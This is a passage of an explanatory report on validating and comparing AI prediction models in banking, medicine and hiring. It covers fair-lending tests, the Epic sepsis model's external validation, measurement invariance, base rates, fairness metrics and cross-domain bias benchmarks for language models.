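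The most detailed federal document is a framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners in November. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI systems as well as more advanced ones. Its sixteen components include human oversight, testing, monitoring and records that allow an audit. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure instead of its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. This approach is a sensible correction to SR 26-2, whose definition of a model leaves out purely rule-based software. But the framework places no new requirements on banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

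### Fair-lending testing

A model can forecast defaults accurately and still disadvantage a protected group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lenders test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and lenders look for it by comparing the files of similar applicants who got different decisions. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification.

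A test for disparate impact often begins with the same ratio that hiring audits use. If a model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70. The lender then has to identify a legitimate business need for the model and look for a less discriminatory alternative, usually by removing or reweighting variables and retraining. Suppose one alternative approves 60% and 51%, for a ratio of 0.85, while the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.79. A lender that kept the original would have to explain why the extra 0.01 justified the larger disparity. This comparison is more useful than the ratio alone because it shows how much of the disparity the lender could avoid and how much predictive performance it would lose by doing so. New York's hiring law requires nothing similar.

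Race itself is often missing from the data. US mortgage lenders collect it, but the rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it for other consumer loans. Testers therefore estimate it from surnames and addresses, a practice that New York forbids in its hiring audits. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, calculates:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / Σ [P(race | surname) × P(place | race)]

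where the sum runs over all racial groups. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surnames tell us nothing more about where people live. When that is untrue, the error carries over into the approval rates, so an impact ratio for car loans is less certain than one for mortgages even if the arithmetic is the same.

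The legal consequences of these tests have changed. For nearly 50 years Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, arguing that the statute's wording does not support it. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the bureau will no longer use this kind of statistical analysis under the act. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August. A neutral variable that stands in for race now violates the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people by race. Accidental proxies, the kind an automated search for predictive variables is most likely to find, no longer violate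 it.

Lenders still have legal reasons to test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders of its own rule. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen the state's fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

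The federal rule may not last either. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it, and in October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second case (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second case, so its view of the law is that of one side in the dispute. Meanwhile, a lender can get the same ratio for two loans and face a disparate-impact claim over only one of them, depending on the type of loan and the state.

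### Reasons for refused applicants

A lender that refuses an applicant must still give the specific, principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) confirmed that this duty applies even when the lender uses a complex algorithm. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B and remains in both.

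Even a simple scoring system leaves a choice about which reasons are principal. The regulation's official commentary accepts a comparison either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. In this hypothetical example, higher points are better:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 55 |
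| Existing debt | 15 | 50 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 42 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt when compared with those who just passed (35, against 25 for payment history), but on payment history when compared with everyone (35, against 30 for debt). Both answers are accurate. The choice becomes harder with models in which the effect of one factor depends on another, because there are no separate points for each factor to compare.

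These notices let applicants help check decisions, which the rest of the regime does not. An applicant told that she missed three payments knows whether she did, and can challenge a wrong record without seeing the model. But she cannot tell from one letter whether the model is biased or well calibrated.

### What a medical model has to show

A bank validates many models for its own use, whereas a medical model often goes from one developer to hundreds of hospitals. The developer should therefore state which patients, condition and clinical use the model is intended for. Regulators distinguish two kinds of evidence. Analytical validation shows that the software processes its inputs correctly and produces the intended output accurately and repeatably. Clinical validation shows that the output corresponds to the patient's condition in the stated population.

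A program can pass the first test by correctly calculating a risk score from a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests, yet fail the second because the score has little to do with sepsis. Analytical tests should include imperfect inputs. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises people's activities from two motion sensors and may become much less accurate when one stops working.

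Neither kind of validation shows that patients benefit. An accurate warning may arrive too late to use, or staff may ignore it. Showing a benefit requires comparing patients' health with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

Clinical results also depend on the site, because hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and how promptly staff record symptoms. External validation tests a model on patients from sites not used to develop it. It should measure sensitivity and specificity, and check calibration the same way banks do. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk each and only 50 become ill, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, and a doctor who trusts the scores will overtreat.

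### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation in this field tested a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to score inpatients for sepsis risk. Epic had developed it on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Their published figures imply this table, for an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended:

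| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (sensitivity 0.33). Its specificity was 0.83, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, and it was poorly calibrated. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

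Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, but changing the alert threshold can't raise an AUC of 0.63. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, since there is no single agreed way to identify sepsis in hospital records. The study covered only one health system, so the model may have performed differently elsewhere, but Epic's figures were a poor guide to this large customer's results.

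These numbers come from an old version of the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled it, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Local training may well improve performance, but it also makes results from one hospital weaker evidence about the version at another, so each installation needs its own validation.

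Researchers have also become stricter about timing. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, evaluated the original model on more than 77,000 hospital stays. Its AUC was about 0.62 for scores recorded before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for scores recorded before doctors had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that they suspected infection. Much of the model's information seems to have come from what doctors were already doing, so a test that ignored timing would overstate how much it adds to their judgment.

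Another system, TREWS, shows that sepsis alerts can be useful. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals. Among patients it flagged before they received antibiotics, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not. This was not a randomised trial, and staff who respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.

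A medical model that works well can appear to get worse when it is monitored after deployment. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the patient's record will make the alert look like a false alarm. Hospitals can reduce this problem by recording what staff did after each alert, or by running the model silently for a while, so that nobody acts on its scores. Other failures are much more obvious, as in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had set off too many of them.

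### Who checks medical models

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, but hospitals also use many predictive tools it has never reviewed, including Epic's original sepsis model. In 2022 the FDA said that software that raises alarms about urgent conditions such as sepsis is a device. In April 2024 it authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore.

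Review before sale works best for a product that stays the same. For models that change, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, under guidance it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might allow retraining on data from new patients as long as sensitivity stays above 0.80 on a protected test set. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

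This resembles what banks do when they recalibrate a model, except that the medical developer commits itself in advance and an outside body approves the commitment. That leaves the developer much less room to change the criteria after seeing the results. But an update can pass the central test and still do worse at a particular hospital.

In September 2025, two private bodies published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and others. Their guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. They said that playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. CHAI also offers a standard model card,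 on which a developer states a model's intended use, training data and performance.

Hospitals can use these materials in 2026 to organise their own checks. The guidance covers how a hospital manages AI, so following it does not show that a particular sepsis model works at that hospital. The card helps buyers compare products, but the developer fills it in, and Epic's reported AUC would have looked good on one.

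When a medical model fails, the hospital can switch it off at once. The FDA can seek a recall or take the manufacturer to court, but only over software that counts as a medical device. A hospital that discovers a failure in non-device software may have no duty to tell other hospitals that use it.

### Earning autonomy step by step

The newest medical systems are hard to validate for the same reason as generative AI in banks. A language model that summarises records and drafts advice does not produce a single risk score that validators can compare with a diagnosis. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes measuring the whole system around the model and using the evidence to decide how much the system may do.

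Their design starts with fixed clinical rules. A language model checks the rules' output against the patient's circumstances, stronger models examine doubtful cases, and people review those that remain risky or unresolved. There are three levels of autonomy:

1. The system watches for discrepancies and raises alerts.
2. It recommends actions, and people review its output.
3. It takes limited actions within set boundaries, under continued supervision.

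A system would move up a level only after showing it is safe and stable at the level below. The proposal contains 16 metrics, three for each of the four layers and four for the whole system. They include the share of answers that stay the same when someone rephrases the question, the share of outputs with a complete trail of evidence, the share of actions within the system's permitted limits, and the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

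The last of these is the same as the bank's comparison of forecasts with outcomes, and is the most direct check on a model whose outputs sound confident. Others are harder to interpret. A low "override rate", the share of outputs that human reviewers change, could mean that the system is excellent or that its reviewers are too busy to look closely. Counts of how often recruiters accept software's recommendations are ambiguous in the same way.

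Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. Zabolotnii and colleagues call the metrics a conceptual framework that awaits empirical validation, and they don't set thresholds. Two of the three work for healthPrecision, a health company. The principle of giving a system each new power only after it has performed well is attractive, and it fits the OCC's advice to match controls to consequences. To apply it, a hospital would still have to decide, for example, how many months of level-one alerts, and how few misses, are enough to let a system make recommendations.

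### Three domains side by side

The older validation regimes in banking and healthcare do more than the hiring audit to check whether predictions are right, but most of their evidence stays with the developer, the user or the regulator. The table compares typical practice.

| | Bank credit model | Clinical prediction model | New York hiring audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | One model for a stated use | One version of a product, then its installation at each hospital | One tool, often with several employers' data combined |
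| Main metric | Observed against predicted defaults, with AUC for ranking | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration | Impact ratio |
| Source of truth | Repayment by accepted borrowers | Diagnoses or other clinical outcomes in patients' records | Records of selections or scores; no measure of who would do the job well |
| Time until the outcome is known | Often a year or more | Hours or days for sepsis; years for some diseases | Immediate for selection; job performance plays no part |
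| Checker | The bank's validators, then government examiners | The developer and hospital; the FDA for devices it reviews; sometimes outside researchers | An independent auditor, usually paid by the employer or vendor |
| Sanction | None for departing from the guidance; penalties for breaking the law or unsafe practices | Withdrawal by the hospital; recall or court action for devices | Fines for a missing audit or notice; none under this law for a low ratio |

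## When the same score means the same thing in different domains

A regulator that oversees AI in several industries might want to know whether a hospital's triage model is more trustworthy than a bank's credit model. It could make both organisations report the same metric, but the two scores are comparable only if the metric relates to trustworthiness in the same way in both domains. This property is called measurement invariance, and survey researchers, who have compared scores between countries for decades, have developed tests for it.

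### Structure, loadings and intercepts

The tests use a simple model of how a score arises:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the score on one item, such as a survey question or one part of an assessment, and η is the construct. The loading λ is how many points the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected score when η is zero, and ε covers everything else that affects the score, including chance.

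Suppose assessors in three industries grade the robustness of AI systems from 0 to 100, and somebody knows the systems' true robustness.

| Assessors | τ | λ | Expected score if η = 6 | Expected score if η = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 10 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Banks | 20 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| Employers | 2 | 8 | 50 | 66 |

A system that scores 50 has a robustness of 8 if it comes from a hospital but 6 if it comes from a bank.

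In *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), equal structure means that the same items measure the same constructs in every group. Equal structure is necessary for comparing scores between groups, but it is not sufficient. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that without it, the groups' scores reflect either different constructs or different sets of items.

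If λ is also equal, a one-unit change in the construct moves the score by the same amount in every domain. The hospitals and banks in the table meet this condition, so a ten-point gain is the same improvement in both. A researcher could validly ask whether extra testing raises robustness more in hospitals than in banks. The employers' scores don't belong in that study, because a ten-point gain there is a smaller improvement.

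To say which industry's systems are more robust on average, which is what the regulator wanted to know, τ must be equal too. The strictest definition goes further and covers the whole spread of scores. Sühr and colleagues give it in *Position*, a 2026 paper that criticises the use of human psychological tests on language models. For every group *g*:

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

In words, systems with the same true level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to.

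Strict invariance rarely holds, according to *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), and researchers often compare averages anyway. One compromise is partial invariance, which requires at least two items per construct to have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Another is approximate invariance, which allows small differences in all loadings and intercepts. Zercher and colleagues applied both exact and approximate approaches to a European survey of values with 90 groups (15 countries in six rounds). The exact approach justified comparing the averages of 37 groups, and the approximate approach justified comparing 73. Simulations suggest that small differences do little harm, but someone has to decide which differences count as small.

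### Trust in scientists, and in AI

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, show how a very large survey can fall short of this standard. They reanalysed a study in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions answered twelve questions about scientists' competence, benevolence, integrity and openness. The study measured how trustworthy people perceived scientists to be, not how trustworthy AI systems are.

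The structure and the loadings were similar enough across countries, but the intercepts were not. When Yang and Ma forced the intercepts to be equal, a common index of model fit fell from 0.950 to 0.921. Researchers usually treat a fall of more than 0.01 as a warning. People in two countries who thought equally well of scientists could therefore have given different answers.

Yang and Ma then tried alignment, a method that looks for a solution in which a few items differ a lot between countries and the rest hardly at all. In their main analysis, it worked for benevolence and openness but not for competence and integrity. In the other versions of the analysis, it failed only for integrity. With the aligned scores, 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed rank, typically by three places and at most by 15.

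This is less serious than it sounds. Leaving out competence and integrity without alignment also moved 62 countries, while alignment alone moved 36, typically by one place. The overall order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.97). The survey can probably still separate countries near the top from those near the bottom, but not two neighbours in the ranking. Some researchers go further and argue that worries about invariance are overblown. Yang and Ma leave that dispute open.

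Questionnaires about AI have similar limits. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that a new scale of trust in AI had the same structure and loadings across nationalities, but that only some intercepts were equal. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 Americans a description of a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app that had worked either well or badly. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.66 for the medical app that had worked well and 2.66 for the one that had worked badly. For the car, the averages were 4.55 and 2.95. The scale clearly responds to performance in each domain, but a separate test would be needed to show that 4.6 means the same amount of trust in an app as in a car.

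The same doubts arise when the scores belong to AI systems instead of people. HarmBench tests how consistently language models refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined the results of 81 models on 398 of these requests in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). If the score reflected a single tendency to refuse, one number per model should predict which requests it refuses. Three numbers per model predicted this better, one each for direct requests, requests hidden in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Their prediction error was 0.258, against 0.322 for the best one-number version.

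Stewart and colleagues also found some requests on which OpenAI and Anthropic models behaved differently despite having the same overall tendency to refuse. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models within each type of request. So two models can get the same HarmBench score by refusing different requests, even though HarmBench is a single test in a single domain.

All these analyses need many respondents or systems that faced the same items. A sepsis model and a credit model have no items in common, so nobody can estimate τ and λ for them this way. Instead, an assessor has to consider what could make the same ability produce different scores, including the base rate, the consequences of errors, the meaning of the records and the decision threshold.

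### Base rates

The base rate made a large difference between two hospitals in the sepsis example, and it can vary far more between domains than between hospitals. The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 throughout.

| Base rate | Cases among 1,000 people | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
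| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The three rows could describe a rare illness, default on risky loans, and suitability among shortlisted job applicants. A regulator that ranked the models by positive predictive value would put the hiring tool first, but the ranking would not show which model is better.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) sorts 22 metrics calculated from counts of right and wrong answers. Eleven of them change with the base rate even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, including accuracy, positive predictive value and the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity. The other eleven, including sensitivity, specificity and their average, don't change, and neither does the AUC. An assessor can therefore compare domains using the metrics that don't change, or recalculate the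 others at an agreed base rate.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that looks for the jumps in share-index futures that follow economic announcements. On the central bank's meeting days, every jump it found belonged to a real announcement. On the first Friday of the month, when the US government usually publishes job figures, 91% did. The figure was 18% on ordinary business days in the middle of the month, only about a tenth of which had the relevant announcement. Someone who averaged the first two figures would have expected about 95%, while the formula for positive predictive value, with the right base rate, gave 17.7%.

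However, Huang and colleagues had to give the formula the program's sensitivity on each set of days, and their counts imply that this sensitivity fell from 0.90 on meeting days to about 0.66 on ordinary days. A model's sensitivity and specificity can change between settings. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) makes this argument with a small causal model, in which a patient becomes ill if they have a necessary cause plus either the marker that doctors test for or an alternative cause. All the usual metrics depend on how common these causes are.

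In the numerical example, all three become more common in a second population, and the base rate rises from 10.9% to 17.6%. The positive predictive value rises from 0.30 to 0.40. A doctor who assumed it would stay at 0.30 would be far off. A doctor who assumed constant sensitivity and specificity would predict 0.43, which is closer but still wrong. Adjusting for the base rate is therefore usually worth doing, but there is little reason to expect it to be enough between a hospital and a bank, where the causes have nothing in common.

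### Costs, records and thresholds

In the row with a base rate of 20%, the model makes 100 errors: 20 misses and 80 false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 20 × 9 + 80 = 260 units. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the total is 20 + 80 × 9 = 740. A hospital screening for a deadly illness may be in the first situation and an employer whose software flags applicants for fraud in the second, a difference that identical scores would hide.

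Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain how costs should set the decision threshold. If acting on a real case brings a benefit *B* and acting on a non-case does harm *H*, it is worth acting when the probability of a case exceeds:

t = H / (H + B)

Surgeons who treat ovarian tumours often use a threshold of 10% risk of cancer, which implies that they accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that removes a cancer. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUC is high enough to guarantee that a model is useful, because the AUC doesn't measure the consequences of errors. A rule such as "above 0.8 is good" would be even less meaningful across industries.

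The records used to determine the right answers can also differ between domains. Suppose a triage model and a credit model would each flag 160 of 200 true cases. The hospital follows up all its patients and reports a sensitivity of 0.80. The bank refuses half of the applicants its model flags, chosen without regard to who would have defaulted. It therefore observes outcomes for only 80 of the 160 defaulters the model flagged, but for all 40 the model missed, and reports 80/120, or 0.67. Had the bank refused everyone the model flagged, it would report a sensitivity of zero. Both models flag the same share of true cases, so the difference in scores comes entirely from what each organisation can observe. The problem is worse in hiring, because the record may be only a manager's rating.

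Thresholds are the easiest of the four to overlook. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test on diabetes data in which a new method seemed to beat a simpler one by 0.089 on the F1 score, with a confidence interval well above zero. Both methods used a threshold of 0.5, and diabetes was more common in the test population than in the original one. When the researchers used the original data to choose a threshold for the simpler method, the advantage disappeared.

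Domains shouldn't be compared at one fixed threshold, because organisations should choose different thresholds when their errors have different consequences. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC alongside a calibration plot and a measure of usefulness. The AUC lets a regulator compare a hospital with a bank without the threshold or the base rate affecting the result, but it doesn't account for differences in the consequences of errors or in the records.

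### The same problem in fairness metrics

The impact ratio depends heavily on how common approval is. If a lender approves 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.95, far above the four-fifths threshold. But the lender refuses women at twice the rate of men, 10% compared with 5%.

Now suppose an employer interviews 10% of male applicants and 5% of female applicants. The gap is again five percentage points, but the ratio is 0.50. If a lender approves more than 80% of every group, its ratio cannot fall below four-fifths. A lender's ratio of 0.95 is therefore poor evidence that it treats groups more fairly than an employer with a ratio of 0.80.

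Metrics based on errors avoid this problem but run into another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a group's base rate *p* ties together its positive predictive value (PPV), its false positive rate (FPR) and its false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of actual cases that the tool misses. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Among *N* people there are *pN* cases, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them.
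2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × *pN*.
3. There are (1 − *p*)*N* non-cases. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 20% |
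|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 200 |
| Non-cases | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |

A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of cases in both. Yet an innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the second.

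Therefore, when base rates differ, a tool can have equal PPV (which Chouldechova calls predictive parity), equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates only if it raises no false flags. Equal selection rates, which conflicted with equal error rates in the earlier hiring example, also conflict with equal PPV and FNR, as the last row shows. The dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk score, came from the conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates. In the data at issue, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

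Setting a separate threshold for each group can shift the unfairness but not remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score, one that corresponds to the same probability in both groups, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. At a common threshold of 0.50, group A has a false positive rate of 26.7% and a false negative rate of 28.2%, while group B's rates are 9.3% and 52.6%. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 changes its rates to 26.9% and 26.6%, close to group A's. By Chouldechova's identity, however, the positive predictive value in group B must then be about 54%, against 73% in group A, so a flag is less likely to be correct in group B. A lender that set thresholds by race would also be treating applicants differently because of race.

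*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against equalising false positive rates, because these rates depend on how risk varies within a group as well as on how the tool treats people. If 500 very low-risk people join the first group in the table above and the tool correctly flags none of them, the group's false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody's treatment has changed. Making predictions worse can also lower the rate.

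This is a strong argument against reading a gap in false positive rates as proof of bias, but the gap can still harm people who are falsely flagged, depending on the domain. A false flag from a criminal risk score may lead to a stricter penalty, while one from a care management programme leads to extra help from a nurse. False positives matter more in criminal risk scoring and false negatives matter more in care management, so a regulator has good reason not to require the same fairness metric in every domain.

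### Improvement over people

One way round these problems is to compare each system with the people who currently do its job. The score is the share of their errors that the system avoids:

improvement = (errors people make − errors the system makes) / errors people make

Suppose nurses miss 40 of every 100 sepsis cases and the triage model misses 20. Of every 100 loan applicants who will default, loan officers approve 10 and the credit model approves 5. Both models halve the number of misses. If the people and the model in each domain judge the same cases, the base rate and many flaws in the records are the same for both. The two reductions are then comparable as measures of improvement over local practice.

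Scores measured against a human baseline are not comparable as measures of how good the systems are. A mediocre model that replaces careless people can score higher than an excellent one that replaces excellent staff. The comparison may also be biased towards the people, for instance when the doctors compared with the model also recorded the diagnoses used for scoring. In hiring there is often no baseline, because employers seldom publish impact ratios for decisions made without software.

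Comparing a tool with current practice assumes that current practice is an acceptable benchmark, which is a value judgement. If recruiters at a firm have long turned away qualified women, a tool that does so slightly less often counts as an improvement, but a rejected applicant might reasonably want a higher standard. Someone must also decide which errors to count, because a model that halves the misses may double the false alarms.

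### Expected harm in common units

A more ambitious remedy is to put a price on each kind of error and add up the results:

expected harm per person = p × FNR × (harm of a miss) + (1 − p) × FPR × (harm of a false alarm)

Expected harm per 1,000 people takes account of the base rate, the harm from each type of error and the threshold. Suppose a triage model and a credit model both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, with base rates of 2% and 20%. A committee decides that a missed sepsis case does 100 units of harm and a false alarm 1 unit, while an undetected default and a wrongful refusal each do 5. Per 1,000 people, the triage model's 2 missed cases and 98 false alarms do 2 × 100 + 98 × 1 = 298 units of harm. The credit model's 20 undetected defaults and 80 wrongful refusals do 20 × 5 + 80 × 5 = 500.

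The credit model looks worse, but if the committee had valued a wrongful refusal at 1 unit, its total would be 180 and it would look better. The ranking depends on how bad it is to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and testing the model can't determine that.

Medicine has a version that needs fewer prices. Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend, subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by the decision threshold:

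net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

With a base rate of 20%, a threshold of 10% and the same error rates, the net benefit is 0.18 − 0.08/9, or about 0.17. The model is worth as much as one that finds 171 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. This makes it easy to compare two models for the same decision. A bank could make the same calculation, but its unit would be a default avoided instead of a patient treated, and someone would still have to decide how many avoided defaults equal one treated patient.

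Even experts on a single decision disagree about the weights. When clinicians from several countries discussed how high the risk of cancer should be before major surgery on an ovarian tumour, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who operates at 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer removed, compared with 1.5 at 40%. Given this nearly thirteenfold difference among specialists in the same field, agreement between hospitals, banks and their customers seems unlikely.

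Adding up harm also assumes that it doesn't matter who suffers it. A loan default mostly harms the bank, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. It would be more honest for a regulator to publish a separate total for each party, but it would then have several numbers again.

### Different profiles from one procedure

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, standardise the assessment procedure rather than use a universal score. Their proposal covers AI agents, such as those built on language models. Each agent would get a "Mindprint", a profile with eight dimensions. These include the ability to tell supplied evidence from invented material, resistance to user pressure, correct use of software tools, and calibration.

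Assessors would start with a shared set of test modules and vary the wording, the order of the evidence and the pressure on the agent. A module might ask a factual question, have the user insist on a wrong answer, and record whether and when the agent gives in. Assessors would then add tests for the domain and adjust the weight of each dimension. In healthcare, they would give more weight to whether the agent declines to answer or calls a clinician when it should. In finance, they would emphasize how current the data is and what controls apply to transactions. Their report would list the agent's version and tools, the test date, the domain, confidence intervals and the conditions under which the results hold.

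The same agent might be acceptable for brainstorming but not for unsupervised triage. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin consider this a strength, and they are right that one grade for both uses would mislead people. The shared procedure lets a hospital compare two medical agents, and lets an outsider check that a hospital and a bank both ran the tests they claimed to run.

A calibration score of 0.8 in medicine does not necessarily mean the same thing as 0.8 in finance. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin list measurement invariance as a requirement, and warn that a question designed to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. They present a programme for building such tests, but no data showing that any of the eight dimensions is invariant between domains. The HarmBench results suggest that invariance will be hard to show, because a single score failed to capture even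 one kind of behaviour on one fixed set of requests.

The weights and the minimum each domain requires reflect value judgements. These are at least public, so doctors, lenders and the people they serve can argue about them. But a regulator with one inspection budget would still have to decide whether a medical agent that overstates its confidence is a more urgent problem than a financial agent that relies on old data.

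## Experiments that use one measure in several domains

One general-purpose language model can screen job applicants, assess loans and prioritise patients, so researchers can give the same set of models tasks from several domains, apply one measure throughout and see whether the results agree. Specialised models, such as a sepsis model and a credit model, have no test items in common.

### One profile under six names

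*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) covers hiring, lending and medical triage in a single test. It uses 48 short fictional profiles: 24 job applicants, 12 borrowers and 12 emergency patients. The profiles themselves contain no name, pronoun, age or place. The researchers presented each profile under six names, such as Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez, which signal a race (white, Black or Hispanic) and a gender. The model received each version in a separate request, so no request revealed the comparison.

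Every request asked for a yes-or-no decision and a score. For applicants, these were an interview decision and a rating from 0 to 100. For borrowers, they were approval and an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5, and for patients, escalation and an urgency level from 1 to 5. The requests used five prompts:

| Prompt | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Direct | Decide at once |
| Reasoning | Reason step by step, then decide |
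| Length control | Apply the criteria uniformly, then decide (about as long as the reasoning prompt) |
| Panel | Simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, then decide |
| Information request | State whether one more piece of information is needed, then decide anyway |

Morla and colleagues call the models agents, but each decision came from a single request, and no model used a tool or received the information it asked for. They used the prompts to test whether more elaborate instructions increase bias. More elaborate instructions mostly did not, and prompt length made no visible difference.

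The flip rate is the share of profiles for which a group's decision differs from the decision for the white male name. The score spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores, averaged over all profiles. If a profile scores 75, 77, 78, 79, 80 and 81 under the six names, its gap is 6.

### Why six scores spread more than two

A language model can give different scores to the same prompt, so some of the spread in scores across the six names is noise. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues estimated this noise as the difference in score between two runs of the same prompt. The spread across names was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial bias.

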